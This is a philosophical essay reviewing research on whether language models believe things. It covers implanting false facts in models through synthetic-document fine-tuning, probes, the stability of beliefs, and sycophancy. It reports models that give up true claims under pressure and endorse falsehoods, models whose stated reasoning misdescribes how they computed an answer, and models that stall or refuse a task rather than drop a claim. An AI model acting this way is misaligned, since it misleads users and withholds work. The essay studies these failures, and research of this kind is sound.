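In *Believe It or Not: How Deeply Do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, Slocum, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran a much more thorough test. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and compared three methods. The simplest was a system prompt. They had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 highly persuasive versions and kept the best. The second, AlphaEdit, directly edits the weights in one layer so that the model gives a new answer about a subject. The third was fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as textbook passages and news articles, which another model had written as if the claim were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

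The researchers tested whether the model used a claim by giving it practical tasks, questions about indirect consequences, and problems that required rough numerical estimates. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Claude 4 Sonnet classified each answer as fitting the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out answers that did not clearly fit either.

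Prompting and synthetic documents both worked well, except on the most absurd claims, and direct editing worked badly. The effects could extend to distantly related questions. For example, a model taught an inverse-cube law of gravity changed its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Models that learned a claim only from English documents also repeated it in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

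With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using more kinds of document hardly affected answers to direct questions about the claim but greatly improved the use of the claim in answering indirect ones. A model can therefore recall a claim well and still connect it to little else.

It is less clear whether the model worked out the connections itself. The description used to write the documents already included implications of the claim, so some of the "indirect" answers may repeat what a document said about bakeries or planets. To test deduction, researchers would have to remove from the documents every consequence they planned to ask about. Models trained on the documents alone tended to bring up the implanted subject where it was irrelevant. Training on the web pages as well reduced this, as did starting each document with a marker that the model didn't learn to produce.

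### Scrutiny and debate

The methods differed more when the researchers challenged the model on the claim. They told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the claim. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, and edited models did badly again. Models trained on documents usually kept it, though this depended on the kind of claim.

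| Kind of claim | Example | After training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended (5 claims) | The uprising against Assad in December 2024 failed | Withstands scrutiny; a specially trained probe can't tell these claims from truths |
| Earlier event (5) | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in August 2022 | Withstands scrutiny; the probe misses three of the five |
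| Subtle technical falsehood (5) | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly withstands scrutiny, but the probe detects it |
| Egregious falsehood (9) | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Often gives way under criticism, and the probe detects it |

The first row is the least impressive, because the unaltered model often favoured these false versions anyway. They said that surprising events hadn't happened.

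In the Kansas example, the prompted model found the error at once and reported that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment. The model trained on documents raised a minor objection about a six-week abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed. More reasoning before answering didn't help either. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning, and let it use up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It changed sides during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

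In the gravity example, the model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This resembles Lewis's conflicting beliefs about Princeton, except that he revised them once he considered them together, whereas the model could go back to the false law in its next conversation. The law would also be very hard to integrate fully. With an inverse-cube force, a slight disturbance would send a planet in a circular orbit spiralling inwards or away, so a thinker who accepted the law would have to rework most of astronomy.

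Evidence had more effect than argument. When a search tool returned a detailed account of the truth, models trained on documents gave up their false claims much more often. That fits the earlier suggestion that a belief should yield to evidence and resist other pressure. But when the same tool returned a detailed false account, the unaltered model went along with claims it would otherwise have rejected. The models may simply give great weight to any authoritative text they are given. That is sometimes reasonable for someone who can't check the text, and people do much the same with encyclopedias.

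*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a later attempt to combine the convenience of prompting with the strength of training, by fine-tuning a model on documents that follow from whatever facts appear in a marked part of its prompt. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model still gave up the claims when challenged over several turns.

### Belief or pretence

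A model could pass all these tests by role-playing a belief it doesn't hold. The forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that existing measures can't distinguish such role-play from real belief. It suggests using harmful claims, because a model might refuse to role-play a belief it takes to be harmful, but says this isn't fully reliable either.

Slocum and colleagues compared their trained models with one they had only told to pretend that the false claims were true. The model told to pretend answered direct questions as expected but did much worse when told to scrutinise its reasoning. It also dropped many of the claims when repeating them would have caused harm, while the trained models kept them. In another test, they trained a model on conversations in which a system prompt called a claim false and told the model to pretend it was true. Once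 they removed the prompt, the model no longer repeated the claim. By contrast, starting each training document with a warning that its contents were false made little difference, except with egregious claims.

This is good evidence that training on documents doesn't produce the same kind of pretence as an instruction does. It doesn't rule out an uninstructed pretence that continues in every conversation. A superficialist would see little difference between such a pretence and belief\*. Someone who thinks belief requires the right inner states would look at the activations.

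With both prompting and documents, ordinary truth probes trained on unrelated statements classified most of the implanted claims as true and the corresponding truths as false. For a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained a probe specifically to separate truth from falsehood across subjects. This is the probe in the table. It relied partly on a pattern that responds to hypothetical scenarios, such as someone pitching a baseball at nearly the speed of light. Some of the implanted claims may therefore be closer to suppositions than to beliefs. But the probe also used patterns associated with things being normal, and the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, so it may have detected the style of the documents as well as the status of the claims.

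*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) concludes that researchers cannot assume a model believes an implanted claim and have to check, much as they would with any other claim.

### One number behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single inferred degree of belief predicts a model's answers, without implanting anything in the model. Their cases were patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases of each kind. Three of the questions were different ways of asking how likely something was, and the other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

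They then look for a number *z* between 0 and 1, the supposed degree of belief, that accounts for all the answers about a case. For a yes-or-no decision, they assume that

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of *z*.

Here β says how sharply the decision depends on *z*, and "yes" becomes more likely than "no" once *z* passes a threshold that α and β fix together. Suppose that two models both have a threshold of 20% for testing a patient, but one has a β of 1 and the other a β of 5. These invented values give:

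| Degree of belief that the patient has the disease | Chance of "yes" if β = 1 | Chance of "yes" if β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 2% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 63% | 94% |

The second model nearly follows a rule, so an observer who knew its degree of belief could predict most of its decisions. The weaker models in the study were more like the first, and the stronger ones more like the second.

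To test the idea, the researchers estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in answers. A single stated probability predicted over 90% as well as all the other answers combined. Weaker models were also more sensitive to wording. They often needed a higher degree of belief to say yes when the question described the decision as a bet, even if the stakes were equivalent. This effect was largely absent in the strongest model.

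Successful predictions of this kind don't require a shared inner state. If 16 competent doctors read the same patient's file and each answered one question without speaking to the others, one number would predict their answers too, although no single degree of belief had produced them. The questions put to the model also concern the same unknown fact each time, so consistent answers show that it uses one claim in several ways, but not how it connects that claim with different ones. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs.

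They also found that a model's degree of belief depends partly on the conversation. They had two models write several different passages of reasoning about the same case and sampled several probability estimates after each passage. About half of the variation in the estimates depended on which passage came before. Each model's weights were the same throughout, so a model may have no single degree of belief about a patient until it has written something.

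### Correct definitions, wrong examples

A model can be consistent about probabilities without grasping concepts. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could apply concepts they had defined correctly. The 32 concepts came from literature, game theory and psychology. In one example, GPT-4o explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

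Models gave correct definitions about 94% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce an example or edit one. When sorting examples from non-examples, they got a little over a quarter of answers wrong, an error rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1.

The researchers explain their findings by how exams work. A few questions can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand it in only a few ways, and the questions detect those. If a model can go wrong in ways that no person would, the same questions are much weaker evidence that it understands. This supports the earlier doubt about the word "shows" in premise 3. But people also misapply concepts they can define. A psychology student may recite the definition of the sunk-cost fallacy and miss it in a story about a bad film. The study tested models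 from 2024 and early 2025, so its percentages may not hold for later ones. It does establish that a good definition is poor evidence of understanding on its own.

### Steps inside the model

All these tests use a model's answers as evidence of connections. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for connections inside the model. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model completed it with "Austin", and they found activity representing Texas in the steps between reading "Dallas" and producing "Austin". When they replaced this activity with the corresponding activity for California, the model produced "Sacramento".

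That is much better evidence of inference than a correct answer, because a stored link between Dallas and Austin would not have produced this result. It also meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use. But the researchers also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, so the model was partly recalling the answer and partly inferring it.

The results for arithmetic were also mixed. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the rough size of the total and another to work out that it ended in 5. Levesque's Book B is tidier, with a table of digits and a rule for carrying. Yet when the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described carrying the one, as a school textbook would. A model's explanation of its reasoning can evidently be as unreliable as a definition. The researchers estimated that their method gave them a satisfying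 account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

When language models can't write out their reasoning, they apparently connect a new fact more easily with one they already knew than with another new fact. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans (2025) taught models pairs of invented facts in separate documents, such as who someone's spouse is and where that spouse was born. When the models had to say immediately where the first person's spouse was born, they did no better than chance. They could combine the facts if they wrote out the intermediate step, or if one of the two was instead a fact they had learned in their original training.

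Later models can take more steps without writing them down. In a post published in January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt reported that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered about 60% of two-step questions and a third of three-step ones without writing any reasoning, compared with about 10% and 4% for GPT-4. A two-step question might ask which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. The answer is radon, because he died at 86. On four-step questions, every model he tested was close to guessing. The earlier reasoner had a similar limit, since it could apply its rules for only one or two rounds. Writing down an intermediate conclusion gives a model another round, because it can then read that conclusion as part of the text.

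### Fractured understanding

The same system can therefore infer Texas from Dallas and fail to reverse a sentence. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes how people see a success and ask how the system could manage it without understanding, then see a failure and ask how it could fail if it understood anything.

He thinks both reactions are partly right. On his account, a system understands some property of a thing if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, stable principles link that model to the thing, and the system can use the model to make reliable predictions. A regularity is real if someone could describe it more briefly than by listing the data, and the description predicts better than chance. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and memorising every example gives none.

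One of Freeborn's examples is a small neural network that learns the shape of a hilly surface. It has about 700 adjustable numbers and learns from 262,144 points, so it can't be storing them separately. Instead, it learns many flat pieces, joined at the edges, that follow the hills closely. A mathematician would describe the same surface with one short formula. The network makes good predictions, but nothing in it corresponds to the terms of that formula.

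Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is that deep learning systems often do understand, but their internal variables don't match the natural ones, and they rely on many local solutions where a scientist would look for a few principles. He leaves language models for separate treatment because he thinks people confuse two questions about them: whether a model understands language, and whether understanding language gives it an understanding of the world. Still, the hypothesis fits the addition example well, since the model uses separate pathways for the size of a total and its last digit.

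The hypothesis would also fit almost any other mixture of success and failure, so it only describes the results unless it can predict where the failures will occur. Slocum and colleagues made a prediction of this kind for implanted claims. Before training, they measured the probability the model assigned to the false answer to a multiple-choice question. On most of their tests, that probability accounted for around 60% of the variation in how well training implanted the claim.

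## How language models hold claims under challenge

Models that Slocum and colleagues trained on a false claim often maintained it through four turns of debate. This resistance is a sign that the models hold the claim. But premise 6 of the two-part account concerns what a thinker loses or has to rework when giving up a claim, and it isn't obvious that a model loses anything when it prints "You're right, the bridge is open."

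### What a model could lose

A person who stopped believing that the Earth is round would have to rethink time zones, satellites and flights across the Pacific. When a model outputs that the Earth is flat, its weights stay the same, including whatever they encode about time zones. It can only adjust its other claims within the conversation, which may be a page long. Models sometimes do this. In one conversation that Sokol and colleagues quote, GPT-4o agreed that the Earth is flat and then described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp and ships that recede without dipping below the horizon. But a novelist could write the same description without believing it, and the model's answer to the next user would still be that the Earth is round.

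Levi's kind of loss, that of information an inquiry needs, applies more easily to models. If a model has agreed that the Earth is flat and relies on this when a user asks for the shortest route from Tokyo to Los Angeles, its answer will be worse. But the user bears most of that loss, and the model loses something only in the sense that a chess program does when its opponent takes its queen.

Some of the newer models that Sokol and colleagues tested stalled, refused to continue or failed the task rather than drop a claim. This is evidence that they held the claim, because we often judge how much something matters to people by what they give up to keep it. In a model, though, it may show only that one trained tendency is stronger than another.

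Social pressure also works differently on models. People may keep a religious belief partly for fear of losing their friends, but a chatbot has no friends, and a quarrel with one user doesn't affect the next conversation unless somebody saves it. However, people rate a model's replies during training, and if they prefer replies that agree with them, training makes agreement more likely. Any social pressure on a model has therefore probably made it more likely to drop claims that users dispute.

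Effort is the least promising sign of a language model's commitment to a claim. Hyland and Albarracin's formula can measure how far a model's probabilities move, but a standard model does the same amount of computation to print "flat" as to print "round".

### Five claims under pressure

A model may resist dropping a claim even if it loses nothing by doing so. Sokol and colleagues looked for this resistance with claims that should be central in Quine's web of belief, not merely certain.

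The researchers chose five claims: that the Earth is round, that people have landed on the Moon, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, all from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each conversation opened with a false statement, such as that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, which the model rejected. The researchers then pressed the model for up to twenty turns. They ran five separate conversations for each model and claim. They appealed to trust between user and model, raised general doubts about whether a model can know anything, exploited its earlier concessions, and criticised its way of arguing, but they never offered evidence against the claim itself.

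Every model eventually endorsed a falsehood or openly suspended judgement. The older models typically did so within three to eight turns, often after only appeals to trust. Some of the newer ones rejected those appeals and explained what was wrong with them, but gave way after more general doubts and criticism. The researchers conclude that the models' resistance "tracked argument quality". A model kept its claim only until it ran out of rebuttals. No model kept its claim while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument against it.

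These results show that models can give way, but not how common it is. The researchers counted a model as giving way if it did so in one of the five conversations. They don't report how often models gave way, or how often they did so in the milder form of suspending judgement. The paper is also inconsistent about whether conversations continued for all twenty turns or stopped once the model gave way.

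The researchers did not compare these claims with peripheral ones, such as where a friend lives. A claim that a model drops after fifteen turns could still be much better protected than one it drops after the first. They also did not put the same pressure on people. They expect people would keep the claim while conceding the argument more often than models do, but by the twentieth turn some might say almost anything to end the conversation.

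The models may also have been going along with the user. The researchers told them not to treat the claim as a hypothesis and didn't count replies that openly did, but a model can do this without saying so. GPT-4o's description of a lamp-like sun reads more like storytelling than a change of mind about astronomy.

### How well a belief survives alongside other claims

Dies and colleagues measure a different kind of resistance. They start from Leitgeb's theory, on which a stable belief remains probable given anything compatible with it, and turn stability into a matter of degree. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile, although the two look equally strong on their own. For a belief P, the measure is

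stability of P = (number of other non-rejected claims *x* for which P given *x* stays above the threshold) / (number of other non-rejected claims).

If a model doesn't reject 500 other claims, and P stays above the threshold given 440 of them, its stability is 0.88.

To find out what a model believes, the researchers trained a probe on its activations to classify statements as true, false or neither. The "neither" examples were about invented things, such as a drug called Alumil. A statement counted as a belief if the probe classified it as true, and as non-rejected if the probe classified it as true or neither. The threshold was the lowest probability of "true" that the probe gave any of the model's beliefs, which could be as low as about a third. A second probe used sentences of the form "Given *x*, P" to estimate how probable P remained.

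The method was applied to 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The median model's average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for what drugs treat and 0.74 for the meanings of words. A belief's probability alone predicted a median of 46% of the variation in its stability for cities, 39% for drugs and 47% for words. The same claims tended to be unusually stable or unusually fragile across models.

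The researchers then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged the model on each belief three times, for example by saying that the user wasn't convinced. They measured how much the model's support for its first answer changed, on average, from one turn to the next. If support went from 0.95 to 0.80, up to 0.90 and down to 0.70, the changes would be 0.15, 0.10 and 0.20, an average of 0.15. Support for the less stable belief changed more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain (83.3%).

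The difference was usually small, with a median of one to three percentage points depending on the domain. Only 11 of the 36 combinations gave strong enough evidence to rule out no difference or a difference in the other direction. Since the measure counts rises in support as well as falls, a belief that moved more didn't necessarily come closer to being dropped.

It is also unclear how much the score reflects the model. Most pairs of claims are unrelated. Learning that Surat is in India shouldn't affect anyone's confidence that Oslo is in Norway, so a low score may partly reflect how easily an irrelevant sentence disturbs the activations. The researchers also trained the second probe to classify "Given *x*, P" the same way as P alone whenever *x* was true or neither true nor false. A probe that had learned this perfectly would have kept classifying a true belief as true for every such *x*,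 so scores below 1 could come from fragile beliefs or from the probe's mistakes. Agreement between models doesn't show which explanation is right, because the researchers used the same statements and the same kind of probe for all of them. The link between the scores and behaviour under challenge is better evidence that the scores reflect something in the models, but the link is weak.

### Agreeing with users

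Most research on how models respond to disagreement is about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which asking "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. Models differ widely. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), an objection without any content overturned 38.6% of the answers that one small model demonstrably knew, 10.7% for a second and 0.8% for a third. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, found that Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its opinion only when over 70% of its simulated peers disagreed, whereas GPT-4o mini did so even when only a minority disagreed.

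How often a model changes its answers under challenge depends on both how strongly the objections push it and how firmly it held those answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately. In an invented example, one model favours the right answer over a wrong one by 3 to 1, and another by 100 to 1. A user's suggestion then makes the wrong answer ten times as likely relative to the right one in both models. The first model now favours the wrong answer by 10 to 3, while the second still favours the right one by 10 to 1. Only the first changes its answer, even though the suggestion shifted the odds by the same factor in both.

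Yao and colleagues compared 13 versions of open models from five families, ranging from base models, which have had only pretraining, to released assistants. Post-training made the models hold their answers much more firmly, without a matching gain in accuracy. It also made them much more likely to back down in conversation. When the user said an answer didn't seem right, the base models mostly kept it. The released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

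Naming an alternative had an even greater effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B" to a correct answer, the post-trained models switched to B between 61% and 100% of the time. Most of them switched about as often whether they had held the answer firmly or loosely. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because evidence should have less effect on an answer that a model has strong reason to hold. Qwen2.5 was an exception among the released models, switching on nearly all of its loosely held answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

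These models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered with a single letter, without writing any reasoning. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave similarly small models room to reason after the challenge, and also counted how often they changed a wrong answer to a right one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls such changes progressive sycophancy, and changes from right to wrong regressive. Here are Lee's results for one model, Qwen3-4B, on a thousand exam questions:

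| Limit on the reply | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

The small loss in the first row could be due to chance, but the gain in the second is unlikely to be. If *a* is the model's accuracy before the challenge, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it drops, then

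change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

Qwen3-4B started at 66% accuracy, so its accuracy rose by 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or about 5.7 percentage points. A challenge helps only if the starting accuracy *a* is less than *c*/(*c* + *k*), which is about 76% here, because a model that is more accurate on a subject has more right answers to lose.

The objection itself may have contributed little to the improvement. The models gave their first answers without reasoning, so a neutral request to think again might have worked just as well. Lee also found that models don't always change their answer when they concede. OLMo-2, another small model, opened 80% of its full-length replies with a concession such as "You're right", but gave up only about 20% of its correct answers.

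### Clinging to a first answer

The same models can resist changing their answers in other circumstances. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models which of two latitudes was right for a given city. They then passed on advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer. They left the model's first answer visible in some trials and replaced it with "xx" in others.

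Gemma 3 12B, the model the researchers studied most closely, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing the answer also made the model more confident, although it gave no new information about the city. On an easy task, the model usually corrected a wrong answer that the researchers presented as its own, so it wasn't simply copying.

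Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. If a model is 80% sure of an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to about 63% under Bayes's theorem. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average about 2.6 times as far as it should have, which in this example would take it to about 37%. When advice agreed with its answer, Gemma gave the advice roughly the right weight. It even responded to an adviser who was right half the time, whose advice carries no information on a question with two options. When such an adviser disagreed, Gemma switched more often than not unless it had been at least 77% confident.

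A model seems to hold an answer more firmly when it takes the answer to be its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models gave up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. A model's stated confidence also may not show how well supported its answer is. Kumaran (2026) reports in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that stated confidence mainly reflects a model's readiness to commit to an answer, and that the probabilities it gives to possible answers are a better guide to whether it is right.

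A model that favors its own earlier answers does hold to them in a way, but it does so because it gave them rather than because of what they claim. People do something similar. The commuter, for example, might become surer that the bridge was closed merely because she had told her colleague so.

### Whether models have a hold on what they claim

Models have some hold on some claims and don't simply print whatever suits the conversation. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, base models mostly stood by their answers when the user objected, and released assistants dropped loosely held answers more readily than firm ones under a bare objection. When given room to reason, Qwen3-4B corrected 43% of its wrong answers but dropped only 14% of its right ones. We would not expect such a gap from a model with no hold on any claim.

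Perhaps resistance is a polite but firm manner that developers train into a model. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported work on reducing sycophancy, which might explain why the newer models resisted appeals to trust. But a disposition that comes from training isn't necessarily only a manner. A law student who learns not to concede a point too quickly has acquired a manner, and it helps her keep beliefs that she had good reason to hold. Sokol and colleagues similarly say that a commitment from post-training could in principle be as central as one from pretraining. They propose testing whether resistance extends to kinds of pressure and claims that the developers didn't train for. If it doesn't, the resistance is better described as a manner.

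A model may instead keep a claim for as long as it can defend it. This explanation fits the newest models that Sokol and colleagues tested better than it fits the small assistants, which often switched when a user just named another answer. It doesn't fit even the newest models perfectly, because some eventually gave up their claim about the shape of the Earth when the researchers criticised how they were arguing, which has no bearing on that claim.

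Compliance from post-training seems to best explain the small models' behavior. The flagship models of early 2026 more plausibly hold or drop a claim mostly based on the argument, but the evidence is thin, since it comes from five claims and doesn't include how often the models gave way. The revised condition on belief requires a claim to yield to evidence and resist other pressure. The older models failed to resist other pressure, and the newer ones did better. Sokol and colleagues didn't test whether claims yield to evidence, because they offered the models none.

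A model may give up a claim under challenge within one conversation, but it almost always returns to that claim in the next, because its weights stay fixed. Unlike any human arithmetic teacher, a model can be argued into agreeing that 2 + 2 = 5 and will still give the next user the right answer.

### Arguments that one can't answer

A sceptic might argue that nobody should be sure of what they learned from sources they can't check. A language model can't check its training data, but most people can't check the Moon landings either, and few could say exactly what is wrong with the argument.

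Giving way to a challenge can look like a virtue, since a thinker who follows an argument where it leads is better than one who stops listening when she starts to lose. A claim that no argument could dislodge would be uncomfortably like Sheryl's view about the farmers' market. Dies and colleagues point out that a wrong judgement which resisted all counterevidence would be highly stable but not reliable. Attempts to make models keep their answers when challenged can have this effect. In a test that left Qwen3-4B no room to reason, Lee altered the model's activations to stop it from dropping right answers, and it also almost stopped correcting wrong ones.

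Failing to answer an argument isn't a good enough reason to accept its conclusion. Zeno argued in the fifth century BC that nothing moves, and for some two thousand years nobody had a fully satisfactory reply, but people were right to go on believing in motion. If an argument is valid, its premises can't all be true unless its conclusion is, so the probability that they are all true can't be higher than the probability of the conclusion. Someone who is 99.99% sure that things move should therefore give Zeno's premises, taken together, a probability of at most 0.01%, even if she has no idea which of them is false. G. E. Moore answered sceptics in a similar way, saying he was more certain that he knew he was holding a pencil than he was of any premise in their arguments.

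The sceptical argument shows at most that one should suspend judgement about the shape of the Earth, so models that went on to print "The Earth is flat" conceded much more than it supports. Suspending judgement is a much smaller fault, if it is one. David Hume wrote that his sceptical doubts seemed cold and strained after a few hours of dinner and backgammon with friends. A philosopher who suspends judgement in a seminar and then catches her usual bus home still has most of her beliefs, and the conversation similarly leaves the models' weights unchanged.

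Lee's formula shows why the right response to a challenge depends on the claim. If a model is right 99.9% of the time about claims as well established as the shape of the Earth, being open to bare challenges helps only if the model corrects wrong answers at more than 999 times the rate at which it abandons right ones. On exam questions that it gets right two times in three, reconsidering is usually worth the risk. A model that could distinguish these cases would reconsider its exam answer but maintain that the Earth is round, even while acknowledging that it couldn't answer the opposing argument.
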